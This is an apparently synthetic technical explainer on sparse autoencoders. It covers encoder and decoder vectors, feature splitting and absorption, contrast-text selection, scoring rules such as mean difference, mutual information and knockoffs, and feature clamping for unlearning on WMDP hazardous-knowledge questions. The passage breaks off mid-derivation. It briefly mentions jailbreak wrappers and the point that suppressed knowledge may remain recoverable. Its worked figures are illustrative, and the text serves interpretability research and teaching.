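# Attributing sparse autoencoder features to tasks and grouping related features by decoder similarity

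## Features, decoder vectors and what it means for a feature to matter for a task

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and then gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite the numbers at one layer in units that people can read more easily, called features. One feature may respond to text in Arabic script, another to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. An SAE has thousands or millions of features. To study or change how the model does one task, such as answering biology questions, a researcher has to find the features that matter for that task and recognise which of them are variants of the same thing.

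### From an activation vector to a list of features

At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called its activation vector. The list has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses as a test bed. Single entries are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than the vector has entries by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many entries.

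An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its first half, the encoder, computes one number per feature:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, $c_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The result, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, is the feature's activation on that token. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector:

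$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a decoder vector, as long a list as $\mathbf{x}$ itself, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector. (Many papers call the units "latents" and keep "feature" for the concept behind them.)

SAE training balances accurate reconstruction against sparsity. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) minimised the squared difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all feature activations, each multiplied by the length of its decoder vector. The penalty keeps most features at zero on most tokens. The paper's three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic, had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, and in each SAE fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the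 variance in the model's activations, so a ranking of features cannot account for the remaining variance of up to 35%.

A toy case with two-entry vectors, three features and no offsets shows the arithmetic. The activation vector is (5, 4).

| Feature | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Activation | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | 5 − 3 = 2 | (2, 0) |
| B | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (3, 4) |
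| C | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | −4, so 0 | nothing |

A and B together give (2, 0) + (3, 4) = (5, 4), which reconstructs the activation vector exactly, and C is inactive. If the activation vector is (3, 4) instead, A's activation becomes 3 − 3 = 0 and B reconstructs the vector by itself. A is inactive even though the vector still has a large component along A's decoder direction.

### When a feature fires and what it writes

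The encoder determines when a feature fires, and the decoder vector determines what the feature then adds to the model's activation vector. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) point out that earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder vector alone. They treat it as an encoder-decoder pair instead.

To measure how much a feature's encoder and decoder vectors can differ, they also compared encoder vectors with the model's input token vectors, and decoder vectors with the matrix that turns the model's final vector into next-token scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder vectors of many early-layer features matched a coherent cluster of tokens, but almost none of their decoder vectors did. By the final layer, over half of the decoder vectors matched one, while encoder matches had become negligible after the first third of the network. In the Gemma-2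 models, which use the same matrix for input tokens and next-token scores, encoder and decoder vectors were closely aligned and their matches followed similar patterns across layers. So how much a feature's firing reveals about its effect depends partly on the model.

To compare decoder vectors with one another, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

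$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In the toy case, A and B score 0.6, A and C score 0, and B and C score −0.8. Length doesn't affect the score, so (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) score exactly 1. Random vectors with 2,304 entries are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.3 between two decoder vectors is therefore far outside what chance produces, though it would be unremarkable in two dimensions.

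Features with similar decoder vectors often have related meanings. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away, and those for tourist attractions in other parts of the world were farther still. But decoder similarity compares only what two features add to the model's activations, so two features may have nearly the same decoder vector and never be active on the same token.

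### Splitting and absorption

A concept is rarely confined to one feature. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on the same model and compared their features for base64, a scheme that encodes data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 512 features had one base64 feature, and the dictionary of 4,096 had three: one preferred letters, one preferred digits, and one responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more. They named this feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues saw a San Francisco feature split into two and then eleven as their SAEs grew. The resulting features tend to have decoder vectors at small angles to each other, so decoder similarity is a plausible way to regroup them. However, Bricken and colleagues found that features both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next, so they don't form a clean tree.

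Splitting does little harm if the resulting features together cover the concept. In feature absorption, that coverage has gaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that track a word's first letter. One SAE had a feature for "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of a feature's firings that are correct with the share of true cases it catches, and a perfect score is 1. This feature did not fire on the token "short", but another feature, which fires on variants of the word "short", did.

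The decoder vector of the "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but the feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Chanin and colleagues found that switching it off reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other feature, but had no significant effect if they first removed the S direction from its decoder vector. On that word, the "short" feature had replaced the main feature as the source of the S direction.

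Training favours a general feature that stays off when a more specific one fires, because this lowers the sparsity penalty. In their toy model, a general concept is present in 25% of cases and a specific one in 5%, always alongside the general one. If each concept has its own feature, which fires with strength 1 whenever the concept is present, the average activations add up to 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. If instead the specific feature's decoder vector carries both directions and the general feature shuts off whenever the specific one fires, the reconstruction is still perfect and the total falls to 0.25. The Templeton penalty also takes into account the length of the decoder vector, which is greater for the merged feature, but the total is still only about 0.27, below the 0.30 for separate features.

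Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a "Cities in USA" feature that fails to fire on New York and Detroit. The paper also shows that an SAE with too few features blends correlated concepts into single features, which it calls hedging, so shrinking the dictionary replaces one problem with another. A Matryoshka SAE, a newer design, has to reconstruct the vector from its first few features alone as well as from the full set. This favours general features and reduces absorption, but increases hedging. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, which *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses for Google's Gemma 3 models, have a training objective of this kind. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann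 and colleagues, 2026) still found absorption in current SAEs, including a soft form in which the general feature weakens instead of shutting off. Those SAEs worked on visual data, so the rates may not carry over to text.

Splitting and absorption make it harder to rank features one at a time. If a task depends on a concept that has split into eleven features, each fires on a fraction of the relevant tokens and gets a fraction of the credit, so a list cut off at some rank may keep two of them and drop nine. An absorbing feature can rank even lower. The "short" feature fires on only one word, so it will be low in any ranking for first-letter spelling, even though it supplies the first-letter information on that word.

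Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, report that the same problem occurs in practice, where split features can have quite different scores but comparable influence on the output. When they filled part of their selection with the decoder neighbours of top-ranked features, success rates rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and scoring method, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. Grouping therefore helps, but usually only a little. It should help more with splitting than with absorption, since a cosine similarity of 0.12 would be too low to make the "short" feature a near neighbour.

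### Three senses of "matters for a task"

So far "matters" has had several meanings. In the loosest, a feature matters for a task if it *fires more* on that task. A researcher collects task text, in which the task is present, and contrast text, in which it is absent, and compares the activations. The next section covers how to turn this comparison into a score. In a clear example from Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic-script feature was active. Such comparisons take little compute, because one pass over the text covers every feature, but they also pick up any other difference between the two samples. If the task text is multiple-choice biology questions and the contrast text is plain prose, features for answer letters will rank high even though they have nothing to do with biology.

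A feature can also *help predict* whether the task is present. The usual test is a sparse probe, a simple classifier that sees only a few chosen features and is tested on examples it did not train on. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* averages the accuracy of such probes over 113 tasks, using the best one or the best five features. Prediction is a stricter test than firing more on task text, since a feature can have a high average there because of a few extreme tokens and not help classify the rest. Features can also predict better together than alone. Chanin and colleagues found one SAE with separate features for capital L and lowercase l, and a probe for words starting with L improved markedly when it could use two features instead of one. A feature that fires only on contrast text also predicts the task, because the task is more likely to be present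 when the feature doesn't fire.

A feature can matter for a task in either of these senses without the model using it. The model uses a feature only if changing the feature changes the output, and as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) stresses, only an intervention can establish that. Templeton and colleagues examined separately when a feature for code errors fires and how it affects the output. The feature fired on a misspelt variable in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. When they forced it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have had without the bug. Many features do not pass both tests so clearly, so Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sort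 features into input features and output features.

This work often uses two interventions, steering and ablation. Steering means adding a multiple of some direction, often a decoder vector, to the activation vector while the model runs, to push the output towards a concept without ruining the text. In the toy case, steering with three units of A turns (5, 4) into (8, 4). Ablation means removing a feature's contribution, by setting its activation to zero or to a reference mean, and measuring what changes. Ablating A to zero subtracts its activation times its decoder vector from (5, 4), which leaves (3, 4).

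Such interventions may serve unlearning, which means removing a body of knowledge from a model while preserving its other abilities. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unlearning from behavioural suppression, which blocks an answer but may leave the knowledge recoverable. Holding a few features at zero while the model runs leaves its parameters unchanged, so by this distinction it looks more like suppression, at least until someone has tried and failed to recover the knowledge.

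## Scoring features by how differently they fire on the task

An activation score combines a feature's activations on the task text and the contrast text into a single number, which researchers use to rank features by their relevance to the task. The score is easy to compute, and most problems come from the earlier choice of texts.

### Choosing the contrast text

Multiple-choice questions on history or law, with the same layout and similar length, are a better contrast for multiple-choice biology questions than plain prose is. Answer letters and question marks then appear equally often in both sets, so features for them no longer rank high. Features for biological vocabulary will still score high, whether or not they help the model answer. Separating features for the subject from features for answering the questions requires a different comparison, such as biology questions that the model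 gets right against ones that it gets wrong.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a misleading contrast in a dataset of human-written and ChatGPT texts. A single feature told the two apart with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the probability that a random example of one class scores above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But the feature fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers were reading activations at the last token, which was more likely to be a full stop in the ChatGPT texts and a space in the human ones.

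The same problem affects work on "reasoning features", which researchers have looked for by comparing text in which a model works through a problem step by step with text that has no such steps. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of selection in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, taking the top 100 features each time. For each feature, they found the few tokens that activated it most and inserted them into ordinary text with no reasoning. This made 45% to 90% of the features fire, depending on the combination. For the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No feature passed every test. Two other ways of scoring the features led to consistent results, so the problem was not specific to one formula.

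Ma and colleagues also suggest why SAEs are prone to this. In their simplified model, the activation vector on reasoning text is the sum of a fixed cue, such as a direction for the word "wait", and a reasoning component that varies from text to text across many directions. The sparsity penalty shrinks every activation by a fixed amount and sets those smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 1, a cue of size 3 keeps an activation of 2. A reasoning component of the same total size, spread over 100 directions, measures only about 0.3 in each, so nearly all of it is removed, and a score computed afterwards can detect the cue but not the reasoning. The model assumes a perfect dictionary and leaves out SAE training, so this is a possible cause that has not been shown to operate in real SAEs.

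Length and position cause similar problems. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared preferred and rejected responses to the same prompts, and noted that many features may fire more on the preferred responses only because those are longer. To correct for this, they grouped the pairs by topic and subtracted each feature's average difference outside a topic from its average difference inside it. A feature with the same average difference on every topic then scores zero. This removes the effect of length, but it also removes any feature that matters equally for preference on every topic.

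In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) examined features found by contrasting bare harmful requests with the same kind of request inside a jailbreak, a wrapper of text meant to get round a model's refusals. Most of the features that helped against jailbreaks tracked position in the text, not harmful intent. A wrapper changes where the request sits, so the two sets of prompts also differed in position.

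The safest contrasts change one thing and deliberately vary the rest. In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for features for following an instruction, such as translating a sentence into French, by comparing each prompt with and without the instruction. When they used a single wording, they got a direction that represented that wording and hardly worked once they rephrased the instruction. So they wrote six versions, including questions and translations into other languages, and looked for features that responded to all of them.

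Another approach is to use one kind of prompt and split the examples by what the model does. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, gave models questions along with a passage that contradicted what the model had memorised. They grouped the examples by whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. Format and length should differ little between the groups, but the questions might still differ, since well-known facts, for example, could end up mostly in the memory group.

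### From tokens to one number per text

A feature has an activation on every token, but a label usually applies to a whole text. Researchers therefore have to choose which tokens' activations to use and how to combine them.

Zhao and colleagues read feature activations only at the last token of the prompt, where the model has seen the whole question and is about to produce the answer. A feature that fired on "mitochondria" ten words earlier doesn't count unless it fires again there. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, read activations on the tokens of the answer. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, read them on the tokens that the model generates itself, because they argue that activations on the prompt reflect how the model processes input, while activations during generation reflect how it produces output. When they adapted rival methods to read generated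 tokens too, all of them improved.

A feature's activations over several tokens are usually summarized by their mean, their maximum, or the share of tokens on which the feature fires. In a text of 100 tokens, a feature that fires once at strength 15 and a feature that fires on 50 tokens at strength 0.3 both have a mean of 0.15, but their maxima are 15 and 0.3, and their shares are 1% and 50%. The mean can hide a feature that fires strongly on one decisive word. The maximum captures that activation, but it depends on a single token and tends to rise with the length of the text, because a longer text offers more chances for a high value.

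Cho and colleagues compared maximum and mean pooling by steering a model with the features each one selected. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests the model should refuse, it scored 45% without steering, 68% with maximum pooling and 0% with mean pooling. They attribute the low score to mean pooling diluting sparse signals. But the pooling rule determines both which features they pick and how strongly they steer with them, so the gap doesn't show the effect of the feature ranking alone. On multiple-choice tests with one-token answers, the two rules gave identical results because the mean and maximum of a single value are the same.

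How much a feature contributes to the activation vector depends on the length of its decoder vector as well as its activation. A feature with activation 2 and a decoder vector of length 3 contributes as much as one with activation 6 and length 1. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, fixes every decoder vector at length 1, so the activation alone gives the size of the contribution. For an SAE without that constraint, multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder vector before averaging achieves the same thing. Otherwise, a mean difference may rank features partly by arbitrary differences in decoder length that arose in training. This rescaling does not change firing frequencies.

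### Mean difference and frequency difference

The two simplest scores compare averages and counts. Write $\bar f_i$ for the mean activation of feature $i$ and $p_i$ for the share of tokens on which it fires:

$$\Delta\bar f_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{task}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{contrast}} \qquad\qquad \Delta p_i = p_i^{\,\text{task}} - p_i^{\,\text{contrast}}$$

This example uses four invented features, A to D, unrelated to the three in the earlier toy case. The task text and the contrast text have 1,000 tokens each, and each feature always fires at the same strength.

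| Feature | Task tokens it fires on | Contrast tokens it fires on | Strength | Mean difference | Frequency difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| C | 900 | 850 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| D | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Feature A has a mean activation of 200 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.40 on task text and 20 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.04 on contrast text, a difference of 0.36. The features rank A, B, C, D by mean difference and A, C, D, B by frequency difference.

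The mean difference and the frequency difference rank features differently because the mean difference is the frequency difference multiplied by strength. B's frequency difference of 0.02 becomes 0.30 at strength 15, while D's 0.03 becomes only 0.06 at strength 2. The mean difference therefore ranks features that fire rarely but strongly near the top, and squaring the activations first, as some unlearning methods do, raises them further. The frequency difference gives high ranks to common features and counts weak and strong activations equally.

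C scores too high on both measures. It fires on nearly everything, and only 51% of its firings fall on task text, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The figure is 91% for A and 100% for B and D. C ranks above D on both lists because a small relative change in a very common feature is still a large absolute change.

Filters can remove such cases before scoring. A limit on how often a feature may fire on contrast text would exclude C. Maximum pooling would also remove C's advantage. If the 1,000 tokens on each side came from 50 texts of 20 tokens each, C would almost certainly fire in every text, so its maximum would be 5 in every text and the difference between the two sides would be zero. Requiring a minimum number of firings guards against scores based on only a few tokens. A minimum of 25 tokens would exclude B, while D would narrowly pass.

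Filters can also exclude the wrong features. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) compares successful and failed attempts by models that control robots, and one of its baselines steers with SAE features. That baseline uses one filter to remove features that fire too rarely and another to remove features that aren't active in both successful and failed attempts, and it builds the steering vector from the rest. Of the four features here, the second filter would reject B and D because they never fire on contrast text, although an ideal task feature wouldn't fire there either.

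He and colleagues' score in SAIF resembles a frequency difference. They used 800 pairs of prompts, with and without the instruction, and counted the pairs in which a feature switches on:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,f_i > 0 \text{ with the instruction and } f_i = 0 \text{ without it}\,\big]$$

The formula leaves out the pairs in which the feature switches off, which inflates the scores of features that switch on and off for unrelated reasons. A feature that fires at random on half of all prompts would switch on in a quarter of the pairs and score 0.25. If A's firings were independent across pairs in the same way, it would switch on in 0.2 × 0.98 of them and score 0.196, less than the random feature. In real pairs the two prompts share most of their text, which reduces the problem, and subtracting the pairs in which the feature switches off would remove it. Bhalla and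 colleagues do this, counting +1 if a feature fires enough on the preferred response only and −1 if it fires enough on the rejected response only.

He and colleagues kept the top 15 features. For translation into French, the highest-ranked features were clearly connected to translation or language, and the thirteenth still had French words as its top tokens. The top tokens of the fifteenth were code identifiers such as "CloseOperation".

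Wang and colleagues combine both differences in Steering Target Atoms (STA), which selects a feature only if $\Delta\bar f_i \geq \alpha$ and $\Delta p_i \geq \beta$. They average each feature over the tokens of an answer and count it as active if that average is above zero, so their frequency is the share of answers in which the feature fires at least once. If the thresholds admit the top half of each list in the example, B passes only on mean difference and C only on frequency difference, so only A is selected. The result depends heavily on the thresholds. With $\alpha$ at 0.2 and $\beta$ at 0.04, C is selected too. Wang and colleagues set both thresholds at the top 35% of features in their main experiment and at the top 4% in another.

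### Mutual information and correlation

Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Zhao and colleagues use it in their method, SpARE, where the label $Y$ records whether the model answered from the passage or from memory:

$$I(Z_i;Y) = \sum_{z,\,y} p(z,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)}$$

Here $Z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and the result is in bits. If the activation and the label are independent, the fraction is always 1 and the score is zero. Unlike the scores above, mutual information detects any kind of dependence. If a feature fires at medium strength on task text and either strongly or not at all on contrast text, its two means may be equal, but its mutual information will be high. Mutual information has no sign, so Zhao and colleagues use the mean difference to decide which behaviour each selected feature goes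 with.

Cho and colleagues use Pearson correlation instead. Their label is whether the model got the answer right:

$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f_i,\,y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}}$$

Here $y$ is the correctness score of an answer, and $r_i$ ranges from −1 to 1. Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, but a program can update it from running totals as each example comes in. Its memory use therefore doesn't grow with the dataset, whereas mutual information needs the stored activations.

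If we use the task label in place of correctness, these scores rank A to D as follows. For the SAIF column, we assume that firings are independent across pairs.

| Feature | SAIF score | Mutual information (bits) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.135 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.12 |

Mutual information and correlation both rank the features A, D, B, C, an order that neither of the simple differences gives. C ranks last because its firing is a poor predictor of which sample a token came from. D ranks above B because neither score changes when all of a feature's activations are multiplied by the same number, so B's strength of 15 does not raise its score. For the same reason, scaling by decoder length changes neither score.

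Labels based on success bias the scores toward format features, because an answer counts as right only if it is in the expected form. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Cho and colleagues took the most correlated feature from each of 25 layers and found that 11 concerned structure, such as colons, XML or code syntax. They steered with only the other 14, which concerned subjects such as medicine and mathematics, and kept 89% of the improvement. The format features therefore contributed little to the improvement, but their correlations with success did not show this.

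None of these rules is best everywhere. Liu and colleagues compared four of them by how well the selected features steered the sentiment of a model's text. In Llama-2-7B, mutual information had the highest success rate (66%), followed by mean difference (60%), SAIF (47%) and STA (45%). In Gemma-2-2B the order was reversed, from STA at 50% down to mutual information at 44%. Cho and colleagues report that correlation outperforms mutual information, but the MMLU scores were 55.5% and 55.0%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs, and mutual information did better on one of two tests of social bias. All the rules also tend to produce long lists of features, many of which add little. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that mutual information can select more than 50 features in a single layer, many of them redundant.

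### Chance winners among thousands of features

If none of the 16,384 features in an SAE had anything to do with the task, about 164 would still pass a significance test at the 1% level. If every token were an independent observation, a gap as large as C's, 900 against 850, would come up by chance about 7 times in 10,000. That looks convincing for a feature picked in advance, but about 12 of 16,384 irrelevant features would show a gap at least that large.

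Tokens are not independent observations, either. All 20 of B's firings might come from one document that repeats a phrase, which would make them closer to one observation than to 20. It is safer to count texts instead of tokens, and to use many texts. Cho and colleagues put the minimum at 100 examples and recommend 4,000. Across five runs, their results had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points with 4,000 MMLU questions and nearly 9 with 108 HarmBench requests.

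The simplest safeguard is to select features on one part of the data and measure their scores again on another. The top of any ranking includes features that scored high partly by chance, and that part of the score doesn't carry over to new data. Bhalla and colleagues use a weak version of this check. They compute each effect on two halves of the data and keep it if the sign agrees, but an effect that is pure noise will pass half the time. Another check is to shuffle the labels, since any high scores that remain must be due to chance. When Cho and colleagues shuffled which answers counted as correct, only one layer still had a feature above their threshold, with a correlation of 0.038.

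Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, goes further and tries to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are irrelevant. The method uses knockoffs, artificial features that imitate the real ones but add no information about the label. It has four steps:

1. Generate a knockoff for every feature, with the same pattern of correlations to the other features as the original.
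2. Train one classifier to predict the label from the real features and the knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. For each feature, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the real feature's weight: $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$.
4. Keep the features with $W_j \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the lowest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\max\big(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \geq t\}\big)} \leq q$$

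The fourth step works because an irrelevant feature is no more useful to the classifier than its knockoff, so its $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The target rate $q$ is the proportion of chance results the researcher will accept among the selected features.

Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, using an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. At $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of 512 features passed it. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower. On average, about 13 of the 129 could be false discoveries, though we can't tell which ones from the guarantee, and the number may be higher in any single run.

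Enkhbayar concludes that only about 25% of the features carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations, but failing the knockoff test doesn't show that a feature is either. A feature may also fail because the sample is too small or because of feature splitting. Knockoffs test whether a feature adds anything beyond all the others, so if a concept has split into two near-identical features, each makes the other look unnecessary and both may fail.

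The guarantee depends on knockoffs that imitate the real features well. Enkhbayar draws them from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which is a poor match for SAE activations because they are never negative and are usually zero. The method also needs more examples than features, so Enkhbayar considered only the 512 features, out of 32,768, with the highest average activation. Of the four features in the example, C would rank first under this filter, with an average of 4.4, and D last, with 0.03. Seven of Enkhbayar's ten highest-scoring features fired on more than half of the inputs. Enkhbayar notes that passing the test shows that a feature is associated with the label, not that it affects what the model does.

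### Sparse probes against ordinary baselines

Scoring features one at a time ignores overlap between them. A sparse probe takes a few features and fits them together. Kantamneni and colleagues select the $k$ features with the largest mean difference in absolute value, so that features for the contrast text can qualify too, and train a logistic regression on them:

$$P(\text{task}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i f_i)}}$$

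The weight $\beta_i$ can then serve as the feature's score. If two features always fire together, the second adds nothing to the prediction and may get a weight near zero. This is efficient for prediction but makes the ranking misleading, because a split feature can score near zero even when it represents a concept as well as its twin does. Weights also depend on scale. B, at strength 15, needs a much smaller weight than D to have the same influence on the prediction, so a penalty on large weights favors B. Rescaling the activations before fitting reduces that bias.

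Kantamneni and colleagues compared these SAE probes with ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the model's activation vector. They used 113 classification datasets, with tasks ranging from identifying front-page headlines to detecting basketball players by name. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best method and then measured its AUC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Most of their results are for Gemma-2-9B.

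Adding SAE probes made the results slightly worse on average. An SAE probe did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but choosing it for those datasets didn't improve the test results. The researchers then tried conditions that might favor a small set of readable features: as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, and wrong labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of them. One likely reason is that a probe on the full activation vector can use the part that an SAE discards.

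Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached the opposite conclusion on tasks such as detecting toxic comments and jailbreaks. Their SAE classifiers often beat both a word-count baseline and a probe on the model's activation vector, but the probe used only the last token, while the SAE features came from the whole text. They summed each feature over all tokens and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, which worked about as well as alternatives that needed more compute. The sum grows with the length of the text, so length can affect the result.

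Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much this kind of mismatch matters. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. On a subset of 60 datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6% when they could take the maximum over all tokens and the baselines still used only the last one. The figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine tokens, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from reading more of the text rather than from the SAEs.

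That result concerns prediction, and a ranking of features can still help show what separates two samples, as the punctuation feature did, although the researchers could also have found that problem with an ordinary probe. Another SAE feature, which fires on ungrammatical sentences, disagreed with many labels in a standard grammar dataset, and a panel of three language models judged about a quarter of the labels in a sample to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, that feature was more accurate than a 128-feature SAE probe or ordinary logistic regression, even though the researchers had fitted all three to the faulty labels.

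A high score can also depend on the language of the text used to measure it. Another feature identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. It would have scored lower initially if the task text had been in both languages, as in He and colleagues' translated instructions.

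## Scoring features by squared activation, and what unlearning experiments show

Unlearning experiments test a feature ranking by suppressing the top-ranked features, which should remove the chosen knowledge from the model and leave the rest. The task text contains the knowledge to forget, and the contrast text contains the knowledge to keep (unlearning papers call them the forget set and the retain set). Most of the experiments below use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

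### The older frequency rule

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, chose features in two steps. They dropped every feature that fired on more than a set share of contrast tokens, such as 1%, and ranked the rest by how often they fired on task text. Neither step considers how strongly a feature fires. Of the four features in the running example, this rule drops A (2% of contrast tokens) and C (85%), and ranks D (3% of task tokens) above B (2%). It drops A even though A fires ten times as often on task text as on contrast text, because the cut-off is fixed.

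They also found that ablating the selected features to zero had very little effect. In Gemma-2B, one feature fired on text about natural selection. With that feature at zero, the model still gave the correct answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats a probability above 0.99. When they instead clamped the feature, fixing its activation at about −20 wherever it fired, nearly all the probability moved to a wrong answer.

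Clamping 10 to 20 features removed much of the tested biology knowledge from Gemma-2-2B. The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model to move its activations on task text towards a random direction while keeping those on contrast text close to their original values. At similar levels of forgetting, clamping damaged answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did, but it seemed to raise prediction error on ordinary web text less.

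### From frequency to energy

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, replaced firing frequency with the mean squared activation, or energy for short:

$$E_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f_i^2\big] \qquad\qquad r_i = \frac{E_i^{\,\text{task}}}{\max\big(E_i^{\,\text{contrast}},\ \varepsilon\big)}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The method keeps the features whose ratio $r_i$ reaches a chosen percentile, then selects the few with the highest task energy. Typical settings are the 95th percentile and 20 features. In an SAE with 16,384 features, the percentile step leaves about 819, and the final list is the 20 of those with the highest raw task energy.

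The paper's first theorem gives a reason for squaring the activations. It uses Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probability of the data is to small changes in a parameter. Here the parameters are the entries of one decoder vector, $\mathbf{d}_i$. Suppose the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, with $d$ entries, equals the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every entry.

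1. Up to a constant, the log-probability of $\mathbf{x}$ is $-\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$.
2. The reconstruction contains the term $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$, so a small change in $\mathbf{d}_i$ changes $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ by $f_i$ times as much. The gradient of the log-probability is therefore $(f_i/\sigma^2)(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$.
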